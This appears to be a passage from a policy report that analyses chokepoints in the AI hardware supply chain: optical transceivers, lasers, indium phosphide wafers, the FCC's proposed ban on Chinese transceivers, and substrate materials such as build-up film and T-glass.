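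Other estimates of China's position differ mainly because they measure different things. Counterpoint Research gives Innolight about 27 per cent of transceiver revenue, but for 2025. For the same year, Cignal AI's *Datacom Optical Component Revenue Surpasses $19B in 2025* (2026) credits Innolight with more than $5 billion in revenue, or about 26 per cent. The two research firms disagree about second place, which Counterpoint Research gives to Coherent, with 17 per cent, and Cignal AI gives to Eoptolink.

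TrendForce puts the Chinese share of contract manufacturing capacity in 2026 at 56 per cent. That figure isn't directly comparable with a share of revenue, which depends on how much factories sell and at what price. Counterpoint Research puts China's share at nearly two-thirds of units but 60 per cent of revenue, which suggests that Chinese modules are cheaper on average. China's share is higher at the speeds that matter most for AI. The Next Web's *The US wants Chinese optics out of its AI data centres* cites LightCounting figures that give Innolight and Eoptolink more than 60 per cent of the market at 800 gigabits and above.

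Cignal AI's numbers allow a rough calculation of the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index. Innolight contributes 33.8², or about 1,140 points, and Eoptolink 14.3², or about 204. Cignal AI puts Innolight, Eoptolink and HG Genuine at 51 per cent together, so HG Genuine has about 3 per cent. The American company Applied Optoelectronics, with sales of $81 million, has about 1 per cent. Those two add only 10 points. The remaining 48 per cent belongs to companies whose individual shares Cignal AI does not give, but none is larger than Eoptolink. If they are all tiny, they add almost nothing. At the other extreme, three of them match Eoptolink and a fourth has the last 5 per cent:

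Lowest: 1,140 + 204 + 10 ≈ 1,350

Highest: 1,350 + (3 × 204) + 5² ≈ 2,000

The market is about as concentrated as one with five to seven equal firms, so its Herfindahl-Hirschman index may or may not exceed 1,800, the American threshold for high concentration. For modules of 800 gigabits and above, the index is at least 1,800, because two firms together hold 60 per cent of the market. Their shares add the fewest points to the index when they are equal, and even then they add 1,800 (30² + 30²).

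Grouping the suppliers by country changes the result. China's 60 per cent alone contributes 3,600 points, and the total would reach 5,200 if all the other suppliers were in a single country. A buyer in a dispute with Innolight can approach several other companies, but a dispute with Beijing would cut it off from more than half the industry, and replacing that capacity would take years. The grouping is by headquarters, so modules that Chinese companies make in Thailand count as Chinese.

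The United States therefore cannot deny China finished modules. Any American leverage must come from the parts that Chinese assemblers buy.

### Signal processors and lasers

Counterpoint Research describes the market for transceiver signal processors as a duopoly of Broadcom and Marvell, both American. A duopoly scores 5,000 on the index if the two firms have equal shares, and more if they don't. In *The Quiet Architect*, the newsletter writer bepresearch puts Marvell's share at roughly 70 per cent without giving a source, which would imply a score of up to 5,800. The true score may be somewhat lower because other companies, including the American firm MaxLinear, also make these processors.

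The newest processors are themselves advanced chips. *Broadcom's DSP Launch Intensifies the AI Optics Race with Marvell* (Burke, 2026) reports that Broadcom announced a 3-nanometre processor for 1.6-terabit modules in March 2026. Marvell's equivalent is also a 3-nanometre chip. Chinese factories still cannot make 5-nanometre chips at scale, so a Chinese company that designed a comparable processor would struggle to get it made at home. Washington would still have to write its rule carefully, because Broadcom and Marvell rely on TSMC's factories in Taiwan, and American controls cover goods made abroad only in specified circumstances.

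Laser makers are more numerous, but few can make the fastest types. TrendForce attributes about 72 per cent of the EML market to Lumentum, Broadcom and Mitsubishi Electric. Even with equal shares, the three would add 1,728 points to the index. For continuous-wave lasers, Broadcom and Japan's Sumitomo Electric have the most capacity, followed by Coherent and the Taiwanese suppliers LandMark and LuxNet, and together the five have about 74 per cent. In 2025, American and Japanese companies made roughly nine-tenths of the laser sales to outside customers for modules of 400 gigabits and above. China's largest independent laser maker had about 4 per cent.

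The laser supply looks like a promising chokepoint for a coalition of two governments, but lasers are already scarce. TechInsights' *AI Datacenter Networking Vendor Spotlight* (2026) estimates that demand exceeded Lumentum's capacity by roughly 30 per cent in 2025, and that the company had to ration output among key customers. TrendForce reports that Nvidia reserved so much EML capacity that waiting times stretched beyond 2027. Some Chinese buyers have presumably already run short of lasers for reasons unrelated to export controls.

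Module makers and cloud companies are responding to the shortage by looking for second suppliers and for designs that avoid EMLs, according to TrendForce. IEEE ComSoc's *Impact of optical component shortages & bottlenecks explained + Hyperscaler’s CAPEX* (2026) cites a LightCounting finding that cloud companies now buy high-speed optics from five to seven suppliers instead of the usual two or three, even though they must test and approve each one. TrendForce also expects suppliers to double the combined monthly capacity for EMLs and continuous-wave lasers to about 50.7 million units in 2026. But Converge Digest's *Lumentum revenue soars 90% as AI data center optics drive record quarter* reports that a plant Lumentum is converting in North Carolina will contribute little before early 2028.

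Silicon photonics has been the most effective way around the EML shortage. Nearly all 1.6-terabit modules now shipping use it, according to Cignal AI, whose *3Q26 Vendor Reports and Key Takeaways* notes that some manufacturers are also replacing EMLs with silicon photonics in a longer-range type of module. A government that based its controls on EMLs would restrict a laser that the industry is learning to do without. The continuous-wave lasers used in silicon photonics are simpler, and Chinese manufacturers have made far more progress with them.

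### Indium phosphide and China's licences

Both kinds of laser start with an indium phosphide wafer, also called a substrate (different from the package substrate under a processor). Sumitomo Electric and AXT, an American company whose factories are in China, make almost 80 per cent of the world's supply, according to a June 2026 Reuters report, and Japan's JX Advanced Metals makes about 10 per cent. If the two leaders had equal shares, the index would be 40² + 40² + 10², or about 3,300. Since AXT is the smaller, the real figure is probably a little higher.

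In February 2025, China began requiring licences to export indium phosphide. *The Material Crunch* (Zhou, 2026) explains that the licensing requirement also covers trimethylindium and triethylindium, chemicals used to grow the laser's layers, and the technology for making these materials. Officials can approve, refuse or delay each shipment. Applications also give them information about foreign buyers, so they can use the system to monitor buyers as well as to deny them supplies.

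AXT's accounts are the best measure of the effect, because every wafer it exports from China needs a licence. The quarterly figures below come from two Semiconductor Today articles, *AXT returns to profit, driven by record quarterly revenue from InP* and *AXT’s revenue grows 162% year-on-year to record $73.4m in Q3*.

| Quarter | AXT's revenue from indium phosphide |
|---|---|
| April–June 2025 | $3.6 million |
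| July–September 2025 | $13.1 million |
| January–March 2026 | $13.6 million |
| April–June 2026 | $30.7 million |
| July–September 2026 | $54.3 million |

AXT received its first export permits in late June 2025, after about four months without any, and its revenue more than tripled in the following quarter. The permits clearly mattered, but the larger increase in 2026 does not show that exports returned to normal. China accounted for more than half of AXT's total revenue in the second quarter of 2026, and AXT needs no licence to sell wafers there. Its sales to Chinese laser makers more than doubled in each of the first two quarters of 2026 and rose strongly again at the end of the third. AXT's chief executive, Morris Young, called these customers a particularly attractive opportunity because selling to them requires no permit. The licensing system gives Chinese laser makers an advantage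 over foreign ones, whether or not Beijing intended this.

Reuters reports that the average price of a six-inch wafer has risen 250 per cent, to $5,000, since the controls began. Some of that rise would have happened anyway, because demand for lasers was growing fast. AXT's delays disrupted supplies to LandMark and another Taiwanese company, VPEC, and at least two large American makers of optical chips asked industry organisations for help in getting licences. As with other cheap inputs, the shortage matters more than the price, because materials, including the wafer, typically make up only 10 to 20 per cent of a laser chip's cost.

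The industry grew despite the restrictions. Shipments of fast modules rose 145 per cent in the year to early 2026, and the licences were in force for almost all of that year. Shipments might have grown faster without the licences. McKinsey's *Opportunities in networking optics* forecasts that production of 800-gigabit modules will fall 40 to 60 per cent short of demand through 2027, and wafer supply is one of several possible causes. The evidence supports the claim that China can slow the expansion of optics outside its borders, but it is not enough to estimate by how much.

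Beijing has also partly eased the pressure on supply. American officials raised the export delays before the May 2026 summit between Donald Trump and Xi Jinping, and China began approving a new batch of exports late that month. Industry sources cited by Han (2026) in *China's InP export relief falls short, suppliers race to secure 2027 supply* thought the approvals were too limited to end the shortage soon. In August, after some further easing, Liu (2026) reported in *Long-term contracts tie up InP capacity due to data center optics demand* that the shortage was still severe and that buyers were signing long contracts to secure wafers.

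One of those buyers was Lumentum, which agreed in July to buy wafers from AXT through 2031 and paid $43.5 million in advance. The deal will help Lumentum against its competitors but leaves it dependent on Chinese permits for another five years. LandMark made the safer choice in April by signing a long-term contract with Sumitomo Electric, which makes wafers outside China and told Reuters that the controls had not affected its production.

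Sumitomo Electric cannot easily replace AXT, however, because it uses much of its output in its own lasers and a new wafer plant generally takes two to three years to start production. Coherent is doubling its indium phosphide capacity in Texas this year and plans to more than double it again by the end of 2027. If such projects succeed, China's leverage will probably be much weaker by 2028 or 2029 than it was in 2025.

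### What each side could withhold

An American ban on selling signal processors to Innolight would probably affect the company quickly, because no Chinese supplier has a significant share of the market. But like a ban on lasers, it would mostly hurt American data centres. Cignal AI estimates that more than 60 per cent of Innolight's business is with large American cloud companies.

Washington could try to separate the two groups of customers by licensing signal processors only for modules that Innolight exports and requiring the company to account for the rest. Each finished module contains a known number of processors, so auditors could compare Innolight's processor purchases with its module exports. The scheme would need Innolight's cooperation, which Beijing could forbid. It also would not affect processors that Chinese buyers had stockpiled or could strip from imported equipment.

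China's position has a similar weakness. Innolight and Eoptolink buy lasers from Lumentum, Coherent and Mitsubishi Electric. If those companies ran out of indium phosphide wafers, the Chinese assemblers would soon lack lasers for their most profitable products. Cignal AI says Beijing could also withhold packaging, passive components and the rare earths in optical isolators, which stop reflected light from disturbing the laser. It concludes that each side could harm the other so badly that the situation amounts to "mutually assured destruction". Beijing can avoid some of the damage to its own assemblers by delaying licences for selected companies, as it seems to have done since 2025, instead of stopping exports altogether.

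The balance will shift as each country fills its gaps. American companies need more wafers and more assembly capacity outside China. Chinese companies need better lasers and signal processors, but their supply of domestic wafers is growing. Reuters reports that Yunnan Germanium, one of China's leading wafer makers, shipped 74 per cent more indium phosphide wafers in 2025 than in 2024 and is expanding its capacity to 450,000 a year.

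### Designing around the missing part

A builder who cannot get enough transceivers could use copper cables instead. Copper needs no laser and costs less, and Nvidia uses it to join all 72 accelerators in a GB200 NVL72 rack. But it reaches only a few metres, which limits it to machines that fit in one or two racks. A builder with weak accelerators needs more of them for the same computing power, spread over more racks, and so needs more fibre. Chinese builders are in this position, so copper is least useful to the people an American control would target.

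Leaving out the signal processor is more practical. A linear pluggable module passes the signal almost directly to the laser or modulator and relies on the switch and accelerator chips to correct any errors. It uses less power, and the builder doesn't need a processor from Broadcom or Marvell. But the chips at either end must work well with every module, and small differences between parts cause more trouble. Marvell offers a compromise that keeps a processor on the transmitting side only. In an announcement carried by TeleInfoToday, Marvell presents this processor as a way to even out such differences in large AI systems. Marvell has an interest in that conclusion, though the engineering problem is real. The compromise wouldn't help a Chinese buyer under an export ban, because the module still needs Marvell's chip.

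Co-packaged optics would change the supply chain more. Moving the optical parts beside the switch chip shortens the electrical path from perhaps 20 centimetres to less than 2, so the signal arrives clean enough to need no separate processor. It also shifts work from module assemblers to companies that design and package chips. Nvidia, Broadcom and TSMC are leading its development, so American data centres would depend less on Innolight and Eoptolink. If the largest AI clusters came to require co-packaged switches, the United States and Taiwan would have authority over the main suppliers.

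Widespread use of co-packaged optics remains some years away. Cignal AI expects modest deployment in 2026 and tens of millions of ports a year by 2030, while manufacturers already ship conventional modules at a rate of about 80 million a year. In autumn 2026 Broadcom was still showing samples of its latest design at ECOC, a European optics conference. Maintenance is one reason for caution. A technician can replace a failed plug-in module in minutes, but a fault in a co-packaged port can put a whole switch board out of service for more than a day.

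Co-packaged optics also needs lasers, usually powerful continuous-wave ones in a separate unit that technicians can replace. Cignal AI notes that Chinese factories assemble some of these units. Switching to co-packaged optics would therefore reduce American dependence on Chinese assembly but not on indium phosphide.

### Huawei's CloudMatrix 384

Huawei's CloudMatrix 384 is the best available test of whether withholding optical parts would slow AI development in China, because its design relies unusually heavily on optics. In *Huawei AI CloudMatrix 384*, a SemiAnalysis study, Patel, Nishball and Xie (2025) estimate that each of its Ascend 910C accelerators has about a third of the performance of an Nvidia Blackwell chip. Huawei compensates by connecting 384 of them, more than five times as many as Nvidia puts in a GB200 NVL72. The complete system delivers about 300 petaflops (300 quadrillion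 calculations a second), nearly twice as much as Nvidia's, and has 3.6 times the memory, but it draws 4.1 times the power.

The accelerators occupy 12 racks, and the switches that connect them occupy four more. These racks are too far apart to connect with copper, so Huawei uses 6,912 optical modules of 400 gigabits each, or 18 per accelerator. In 2022 Nvidia considered a similar system that would have joined 256 of its H100 chips with optics, but abandoned it because the transceivers made it too expensive, power-hungry and unreliable. Huawei accepted those drawbacks because it had no better chips to use, and because electricity is less scarce in China.

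Huawei's machine needs 18 transceivers per accelerator, and Patel and colleagues identify them as linear pluggable modules, which have no signal processor. Banning Broadcom and Marvell from selling signal processors to Chinese companies would therefore not prevent Huawei from building more of these machines. The ban would do more damage to Chinese companies that make 800-gigabit and 1.6-terabit modules, and so to their American customers. Counterpoint Research finds that Chinese cloud companies mostly still use 100- or 400-gigabit modules.

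The lasers are harder for Huawei to avoid. If China built 1.2 million Ascend accelerators in 2027, the lower of two estimates by Goujon and colleagues, and connected them all as in the CloudMatrix 384, it would need about 21.6 million modules. That is half as many as the world shipped in 2025. Those modules would need about 43 million continuous-wave lasers with silicon photonics, or about 86 million EMLs.

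China could already supply part of this. Its largest independent laser maker sold on the order of ten million continuous-wave lasers in 2025, roughly a quarter of the 43 million, up from about a million the year before. Many of those went into modules for export, but Beijing could keep them at home in a crisis. Other Chinese companies also make continuous-wave lasers in volume, and AXT's sharply rising sales of wafers to Chinese laser makers suggest that output has grown a great deal since. At the capacity TrendForce projects for 2026, 43 million lasers would be only about 7 per cent of a year's world production. Smugglers would therefore have to divert only a small fraction of output, and each laser is the size of a grain of sand.

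A ban on foreign lasers would therefore probably cause Huawei some months of difficulty, when a shortage of high-bandwidth memory may limit its production anyway. It would matter more for the next generation of equipment. Chinese companies are still working to bring 200-gigabit EMLs and the most powerful continuous-wave lasers to market, while Lumentum demonstrated a 400-gigabit EML in 2026. Leaving out the signal processor also gets harder as lanes get faster, because the signal has less margin for error. If Huawei's future systems need much faster links, American and Japanese suppliers could regain some of the leverage they lack with the 400-gigabit design, unless Chinese laser makers have caught up by then.

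## The American plan to bar Chinese transceivers

In August 2026 Reuters reported that the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates American telecommunications, was drafting a ban on imports of new models of Chinese optical transceivers. Officials hoped to publish it before the end of the year. The plan tests whether a government can use a component other than the chip as a chokepoint, but an import ban takes away a supplier's customers, whereas an export control cuts off a buyer's supply. This ban would not deprive Chinese data centres of modules, and if Innolight lost its American orders, Chinese buyers might get their modules sooner and more cheaply.

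The plan therefore provides almost no evidence about whether Washington could slow AI development in China. It is better evidence of how long very rich buyers need to replace a part, how a regulator can decide which products are Chinese, and how hard domestic companies will fight. The replacement times also give some idea of what would happen if Beijing stopped exporting transceivers, which would be harsher because Beijing could cut off existing transceiver models as well as new ones.

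### From the Pentagon's list to a draft ban

The Pentagon added Innolight to its list of Chinese military companies in June 2026, eight months after Stephen Feinberg recommended the listing. Innolight's shares fell 13 per cent when Reuters reported the FCC's plan in August, according to Caixin Global's *China's AI Component Powerhouse Faces Geopolitical Reckoning* (2026).

American technology companies objected quickly. On 13 August the Information Technology Industry Council, a lobbying group, wrote to the FCC asking it not to restrict transceivers. A few weeks later Microsoft and several other firms made the same request at the White House, in meetings with officials from the National Security Council and the Office of Science and Technology Policy. Reuters reported the meetings in November, in a story that AsiaOne republished as *Microsoft presses Trump to scuttle ban on Chinese data centre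 tech* (2026). Microsoft has 35 data centres under construction in the United States and plans another 134. John Miller, the council's general counsel, told Reuters that a ban could nearly halt construction. He said many cloud companies have already bought their AI chips, which would sit idle without transceivers to connect them.

In Congress, by contrast, a bipartisan group introduced a bill in September to keep Chinese-made transceivers out of sensitive federal systems, and the House Select Committee urged the FCC to go ahead with its ban. But in October, Morgan Stanley told clients that the administration was considering a much narrower measure, covering only modules that carry 3.2 terabits a second. Two of Reuters' sources confirmed in November that this was an option. The FCC had still not discussed the matter publicly.

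Cignal AI doubted from the start that a ban would last. The administration had exempted transceivers from its 2025 tariffs, and the Commerce Department had shelved restrictions on Chinese data-centre equipment after the October 2025 trade truce. The narrower option suggests the lobbying has had some effect, though officials may also have wanted to protect the truce.

### How the Covered List works

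Most electronic devices that emit radio energy need the FCC's authorisation before anyone may import or sell them in the United States. The fast digital circuits in transceivers emit some radio energy unintentionally, so the FCC can regulate transceivers even though they send data as light. The FCC cannot authorise anything on its Covered List, a register of equipment that poses an unacceptable risk to national security. The law firm Arnold & Porter expects the government to use this list for transceivers (*The FCC’s Next Move on Supply Chain Security*, 2026).

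The FCC publishes the list but cannot add to it on its own. Congress, the Commerce Department or the government's national security agencies must first determine that the equipment is dangerous. The listing can then follow quickly. According to an FCC (2026) notice, a group convened by the White House sent the FCC its findings on foreign-made power inverters and robots on 27 July 2026, and the FCC listed both the next day.

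A listing blocks new authorisations but leaves old ones in force, so by default it bans only "new models". But since October 2025 the FCC has also had a procedure for stopping further imports of equipment it has already authorised. *FCC Introduces New Bans on Chinese-Produced Equipment Linked to Cyber Risks* (2026), a brief from the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, reports that in June the FCC moved to bar listed companies' older models. Officials could start with new transceivers and extend the ban to older ones later.

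It is also unclear what would count as new. Cignal AI thinks the term would cover revised and cheaper versions of existing 800-gigabit and 1.6-terabit modules. The FCC's treatment of other products supports this reading. Its rules would have stopped makers of foreign drones and routers from changing already authorised models, so its engineers had to issue waivers even for security updates. In May and June 2026 they also began allowing limited hardware changes to routers, because manufacturers could not get some of the original parts. Transceiver makers face shortages too. Without similar waivers, a company that replaced a scarce laser with another type might lose the right to sell an approved module.

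### The security argument

Officials fear that Beijing could use transceivers to steal data, install malware or disrupt American data centres. The FCC's *Third Report and Order and Third Further Notice of Proposed Rulemaking* (2026) explains the technical basis for such fears, though it covers digital components in general. David Feith and Michael Sobolik of the Hudson Institute, a think tank, told the FCC that attackers could exploit transceivers and other parts, and that the danger was greatest in data centres. Another commenter, Chris McGuire, argued that these parts run their own firmware beneath a device's operating system, where tampering lasts longer and is harder to find. The FCC agreed that ordinary security software is not designed to detect malicious circuits, which could lie dormant for years.

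Cignal AI sees no real security risk, because a transceiver cannot store or analyse the data passing through it. It also has no management connection to the outside world, since it is controlled by its host, the switch or server that holds it, which is not Chinese. Cloud companies often encrypt the link as well. Irrational Analysis, in *[Market Memo] Orange Man Attempted Chinese Transceiver Ban*, an anonymous newsletter by a semiconductor investor, adds that the host communicates with the transceiver through a limited set of commands protected by cryptographic signatures. To install malware, an attacker would have to hide a program in the transceiver, defeat that protection and exploit a flaw in the host.

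These are good answers to the fears about theft and malware, but they do less to rule out disruption. Encryption cannot keep a faulty module working, and a manufacturer could in principle program its modules to fail on a chosen date without any outside signal. It is less clear that any manufacturer would do this to its best customers. Schuman (2026), in *With FCC ban on new Chinese-made optical transceivers for DCs likely*, reports that security consultants disagree about how seriously to take the risk.

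Some officials also want to avoid repeating the experience with Huawei, whose equipment American telephone companies had to remove. Congress provided about $1.9 billion to help small carriers replace Huawei and ZTE equipment, according to 观察者网's *不少对美“光模块禁令”的解读，混淆了一些概念* (2026), a commentary from a Chinese news site. Cignal AI estimates that American companies had installed only about $150 million of Huawei equipment. Even allowing for ZTE's share, removal seems to have cost far more than the original purchases, which is a reason to act before a product spreads. Transceivers are different because technicians can unplug one in minutes, and the difficulty is finding a replacement.

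### Replacing Chinese output

Counterpoint Research concludes that Western manufacturers could not replace the output of Innolight and Eoptolink within 12 to 24 months. Irrational Analysis expects the United States and China to take two to three years to separate their supply chains, and Cignal AI also expects it to take years. Analysts cited by Caixin Global estimate that non-Chinese makers could meet only 20 to 30 per cent of demand if the United States lost access to Chinese modules. Non-Chinese companies already earn about 40 per cent of the revenue from data-centre optics, so that estimate presumably refers to the fastest modules. All of these figures are analysts' judgements.

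A ban would strain module assembly before it strained the supply of lasers, though lasers are scarce too. Competitors could buy any foreign lasers that Innolight could no longer use, but they could not use its factories. Coherent has module factories, but some of them are in China. Lumentum left the module business and returned only recently, by buying Cloud Light. Counterpoint Research finds that both companies lack the cleanrooms and automated packaging lines to take over, and cannot yet produce good modules at the necessary scale.

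Alignment is especially difficult. In active alignment, a machine switches on the laser and moves the optical parts by tiny amounts until the most light gets through, then fixes them in place. According to Irrational Analysis, Chinese companies have built their own alignment machines, which work faster and waste fewer modules than Western ones. Silicon photonics eases the laser shortage but requires much more alignment, which adds to the load on assembly lines.

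A new factory must also test its modules and get cloud companies to approve them, so it could be complete for months before it sold anything to Microsoft or Google.

Companies also have reason to hesitate before building one. American laser makers earn their best margins on components and, according to Cignal AI, do not want to make modules. Contract manufacturers such as Fabrinet would welcome the work, but they would have to invest heavily without knowing whether Washington would reverse the ban six months later. The market is already short of modules, and McKinsey expects production of 1.6-terabit modules to fall short of demand by 30 to 40 per cent through 2029.

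Miller's warning that construction could nearly stop fits a complete ban better than a ban on new models. Irrational Analysis points out that data-centre operators have already approved the available types of 1.6-terabit module and could probably keep buying them. But if Cignal AI is right about revised designs, that protection would weaken as manufacturers updated their products.

### Deciding which modules are Chinese

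Innolight uses the brand TeraHop for its business outside China. Cignal AI imagines a TeraHop module with a Marvell signal processor and Lumentum optics, assembled in Malaysia, and asks whether it would count as Chinese. The answer depends on whether the government bans specific companies' products, products made in China, or all products made abroad.

| Module | Ban on Innolight's products | Ban on modules made in China | Ban on all foreign-made modules |
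|---|---|---|---|
| Innolight module assembled in China | Stops it | Stops it | Stops it |
| Same module with an American company's label | Stops it | Stops it | Stops it |
| TeraHop module assembled in Malaysia | Probably stops it | Lets it in | Stops it unless officials approve it |
| Innolight design made in Malaysia by an independent licensee | Unclear | Lets it in | Stops it unless officials approve it |
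| American company's module assembled in Thailand | Lets it in | Lets it in | Stops it unless officials approve it |

A ban on Chinese-made modules would be the easiest to avoid. *FCC靴子落地，国产光模块可以松一口气了？*, an article on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn (华尔街见闻), says that by 2025 leading Chinese suppliers' factories outside China could meet American demand on their own. If that is even roughly true, such a ban would move some assembly out of China but leave American data centres dependent on the same companies.

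A ban on named companies would also cover modules they make in Thailand or Malaysia. *FCC Expands Covered List Prohibitions to Devices with Certain Logic-Bearing Hardware Components* (2026), a summary by the law firm Wiley, describes a proposed FCC definition of a device's producer that includes any company with substantial responsibility for a major stage, such as design or assembly. Several companies could therefore count as producers of one module. Subsidiaries and affiliates of a listed company are also covered, and relabeling a module does not exempt it.

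Licensing is harder to deal with. Irrational Analysis reports that Innolight, Eoptolink and others have set up American-registered companies that license their designs and manufacture in South-East Asia. Eagle Electronics, an American manufacturer, objected that a test based only on a design's origin would prevent companies from bringing foreign technology home, and the FCC has since said it did not intend such a test. Chinese suppliers are also trying joint ventures. TFC, a Chinese maker of optical components, owns 35 per cent of a Singapore venture formed in 2026, which the Wallstreetcn article presents as a way around the Covered List. That may be optimistic, since the FCC could decide that the venture is an affiliate or that TFC controls a major stage of production.

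Naming a company would also affect other firms' products that contain its digital parts. According to the law firm Pillsbury, under a rule that took effect on 13 October, the FCC refuses to authorise a device containing such a part if it would refuse the same device from the listed company. If the government listed Innolight's transceivers, another firm could not get authorisation for a new transceiver containing an Innolight circuit. A switch containing that circuit would be unaffected unless the listing also covered Innolight's switches. The rule was meant to extend existing listings to parts, so Innolight's absence from it does not show that officials have dropped the separate ban, although Chinese investors were relieved in September that the rule named no Chinese transceiver maker.

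Recent listings of drones, routers, inverters and robots cover whole categories of foreign-made products. Arnold & Porter expects the same for transceivers, while Cignal AI interprets Reuters' August report to mean that the restrictions would apply to named companies. A worldwide ban would close the Malaysian route, but it would also cover American designs assembled abroad, including modules from Fabrinet's factories in Thailand, and so restrict the suppliers the government needed to replace Innolight.

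Officials could exempt those suppliers through Conditional Approvals, which the Pentagon or the Department of Homeland Security can grant to companies that submit a detailed plan for moving production to the United States. Applicants must also disclose their full supply chains, so Washington would learn much about the modules in American data centres, but nothing about what Chinese builders buy. The approvals would take work, and the FCC had to correct earlier category bans soon after issuing them. Morrison Foerster's *Foreign-Produced Technology in the Crosshairs* reports that the FCC cut back its drone listing within two weeks because it was too broad. The FCC also narrowed its July listing of inverters in August.

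### Limiting the ban to 3.2 terabits

A ban that started with 3.2-terabit modules would avoid most of the immediate damage. Manufacturers do not expect to produce these modules in volume until 2028, and Morgan Stanley expects widespread installation in 2029. Cloud companies could keep buying Chinese 800-gigabit and 1.6-terabit modules in the meantime. American optical companies would have about two years to build factories, with more confidence that customers would need the factories' output.

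The limit would still hurt Innolight, which Cignal AI expects to be a leading maker of 3.2-terabit modules. American cloud companies would have to choose other suppliers while they were designing the networks that would use those modules. This makes the limit a plausible industrial policy, because changing suppliers is much easier before a product enters production than after thousands of machines depend on it.

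The plan is much weaker as a security measure. If Chinese modules could bring down a data centre, the government would be letting companies install millions more before the ban had any effect, and those modules would remain in use for years. A speed threshold also makes little sense as a measure of danger, since the argument about hidden circuits applies to slower modules too.

Builders could also stay below the threshold, as Nvidia did when it designed chips for China. Two 1.6-terabit modules can carry as much data as one 3.2-terabit module, though they take up more space and probably use more power. Innolight has said it is taking part in a Google project for 2.4-terabit modules, which would fall below the threshold. The government would have to decide whether optical parts mounted near or beside the switch chip count as transceivers. If they don't count, Chinese suppliers could keep selling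 optics in that form.

The September bill limits the damage by restricting certain users rather than certain transceiver speeds. It would apply to sensitive federal systems, much as Congress has used military procurement to restrict Chinese circuit boards. The government could protect its most important networks without waiting for 3.2-terabit modules, and commercial data centres could keep using Chinese transceivers. But federal orders for these systems would probably be too small on their own to pay for the factories needed to replace Innolight.

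### Retaliation

The Chinese embassy in Washington told Reuters in August that China would respond to any action that caused material harm to its interests. Beijing could most easily do so by using its licensing system for indium phosphide to delay wafers for American laser makers. 华尔街见闻 reports that China took a similar step against Japan in January 2026, when it banned exports of indium phosphide and several related materials to Japanese military users and required close checks on civilian buyers.

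Such delays would be particularly damaging after an American ban. Lumentum and Coherent would need more wafers as customers turned to them to replace Chinese modules, so a shortage of lasers could add to the shortage of assembly capacity. Beijing would have to weigh this disruption against the harm to its own module makers.

A 3.2-terabit limit would give Beijing less reason to retaliate immediately, because Chinese exporters would lose no existing sales. It would also give Chinese companies time to prepare. Beijing wants domestic suppliers to provide 45 per cent of the country's 200-gigabit EMLs by 2028, according to Caixin Global. If Chinese laser makers reach that target, Beijing could restrict wafer exports in 2028 with less damage to Innolight and Eoptolink than the same restriction would cause today.

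## Package substrates, build-up film and glass cloth

Japan has most of the power to interrupt the supply of package substrates, whereas China and the United States can each interrupt the supply of transceivers. Many companies make substrates, but almost all of them depend on two Japanese suppliers. Ajinomoto makes more than 95 per cent of the insulating film used in the wiring layers, and Nittobo makes about 90 per cent of T-glass, the cloth that keeps large substrates flat. A Chinese accelerator maker that lost access to both the film and the cloth would have no established supplier outside Japan, so these materials look like better candidates for denial than transceivers or lasers.

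### Building a substrate

Production starts with the core, the stiff sheet in the middle of the substrate. Laminate makers press copper foil, woven glass cloth and epoxy resin together under heat, as TrendForce's *What Is Glass Fiber Fabric and Why Is T-Glass Critical* (2025) explains. The substrate maker drills holes through this copper-clad laminate and plates them with copper so current can pass from one face to the other.

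The maker then builds up the wiring in layers on both faces of the core. The maker presses a sheet of build-up film onto each face and bakes it hard. A laser drills tiny holes through the film to the copper beneath. A chemical bath coats the whole surface with a very thin layer of copper. The maker covers this copper with a light-sensitive resist and opens channels in the resist where the wires should go. Electroplating fills the channels and holes with copper. The maker strips off the resist, etches away the thin copper between the wires, and starts again with another sheet of film. A substrate labelled 9-X-9 has nine built-up layers on each side of a core with X layers.

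A serious flaw in any layer ruins the substrate, so losses accumulate. If 98 per cent of substrates survived each round, about 83 per cent would survive nine rounds and 75 per cent would survive fourteen. Each flaw is more expensive on a larger substrate, because fewer fit on a panel. According to Meritz Securities, a broker cited in *'Insulating Film' Emerges as a New Bottleneck for AI Chips* (Song, 2026), a panel 515 millimetres square yields 270 substrates of 830 square millimetres but only 20 of 10,000.

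AI substrates are growing in both area and layers. The Japanese substrate maker Ibiden expects advanced substrates to grow from 80 millimetres square in 2025 to 110 in 2028, and from nine built-up layers a side to twelve, according to 中金在线's *中泰证券：AI封装升级驱动 供给刚性缺口下国产替代窗口已至* (2026), a summary of research by the Chinese broker Zhongtai Securities. Each substrate would then need about two and a half times as much film:

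(110 / 80)² × (12 / 9) ≈ 2.5

Zhongtai forecasts that world demand for build-up film will rise from 14.2 million square metres in 2024 to 41.2 million in 2028. The broker is recommending Chinese producers of the film to investors, so it has an incentive to forecast high demand, but the growth in film per substrate follows directly from Ibiden's plans.

### Why large packages warp

Most materials expand when heated. The expansion equals the material's length times the temperature change times its coefficient of thermal expansion. Silicon's coefficient is about 3 parts per million per degree, copper's is about 17, and most resins have higher ones. Soldering a package to a circuit board heats the package by more than 200 degrees. With a 200-degree rise, a 100-millimetre length of unconstrained copper would grow by about 0.34 millimetres, and the same length of silicon by about 0.06.

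In a package these materials are bonded together, so the mismatch bends the whole stack. A strip of length *L* bent to a radius *R* bows by about *L*²/(8*R*). If the materials, thicknesses and temperatures stay the same, so does the radius, and the bow grows with the square of the length. Increasing the length from 80 to 110 millimetres would increase the bow by 89 per cent. Too much bow lifts some of the contacts away from the board while the solder is molten, or cracks the joints later.

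T-glass expands by 2.8 parts per million per degree, almost the same as silicon. In the core, its cloth restrains the surrounding resin and copper and adds stiffness. Nittobo plans to introduce a version that expands by 2.0 parts per million per degree as early as 2028, according to TrendForce's *Nittobo Reportedly Plans 2028 Next-Gen T-Glass* (2026). Substrate makers can also limit warping by using more cloth. TrendForce found in 2025 that they were doubling the T-glass in the core layers, which helps explain why the cloth ran short.

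### Three markets with different structures

Analysts often use "ABF shortage" to mean a shortage of substrates, build-up film or glass cloth. These three markets differ greatly in how concentrated they are.

| Market | Leading suppliers | Largest share | HHI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Package substrates | Unimicron, Ibiden and others | No dominant firm | Uncertain, but far below the other two |
| Build-up film | Ajinomoto | Over 95% | At least 9,025 |
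| T-glass | Nittobo | About 90% | At least 8,100 |

*Global ABF (Ajinomoto Build-up Film) Substrate Industry Growth and Trends*, a market study, lists seventeen substrate makers: five Taiwanese, four Japanese, four mainland Chinese, three South Korean and one Austrian (AT&S). If all seventeen had equal market shares, the Herfindahl-Hirschman index of market concentration would be about 590. The real figure must be higher because the firms differ in size. Fewer of them can make the largest AI substrates, but a buyer refused by one can still approach others in several countries.

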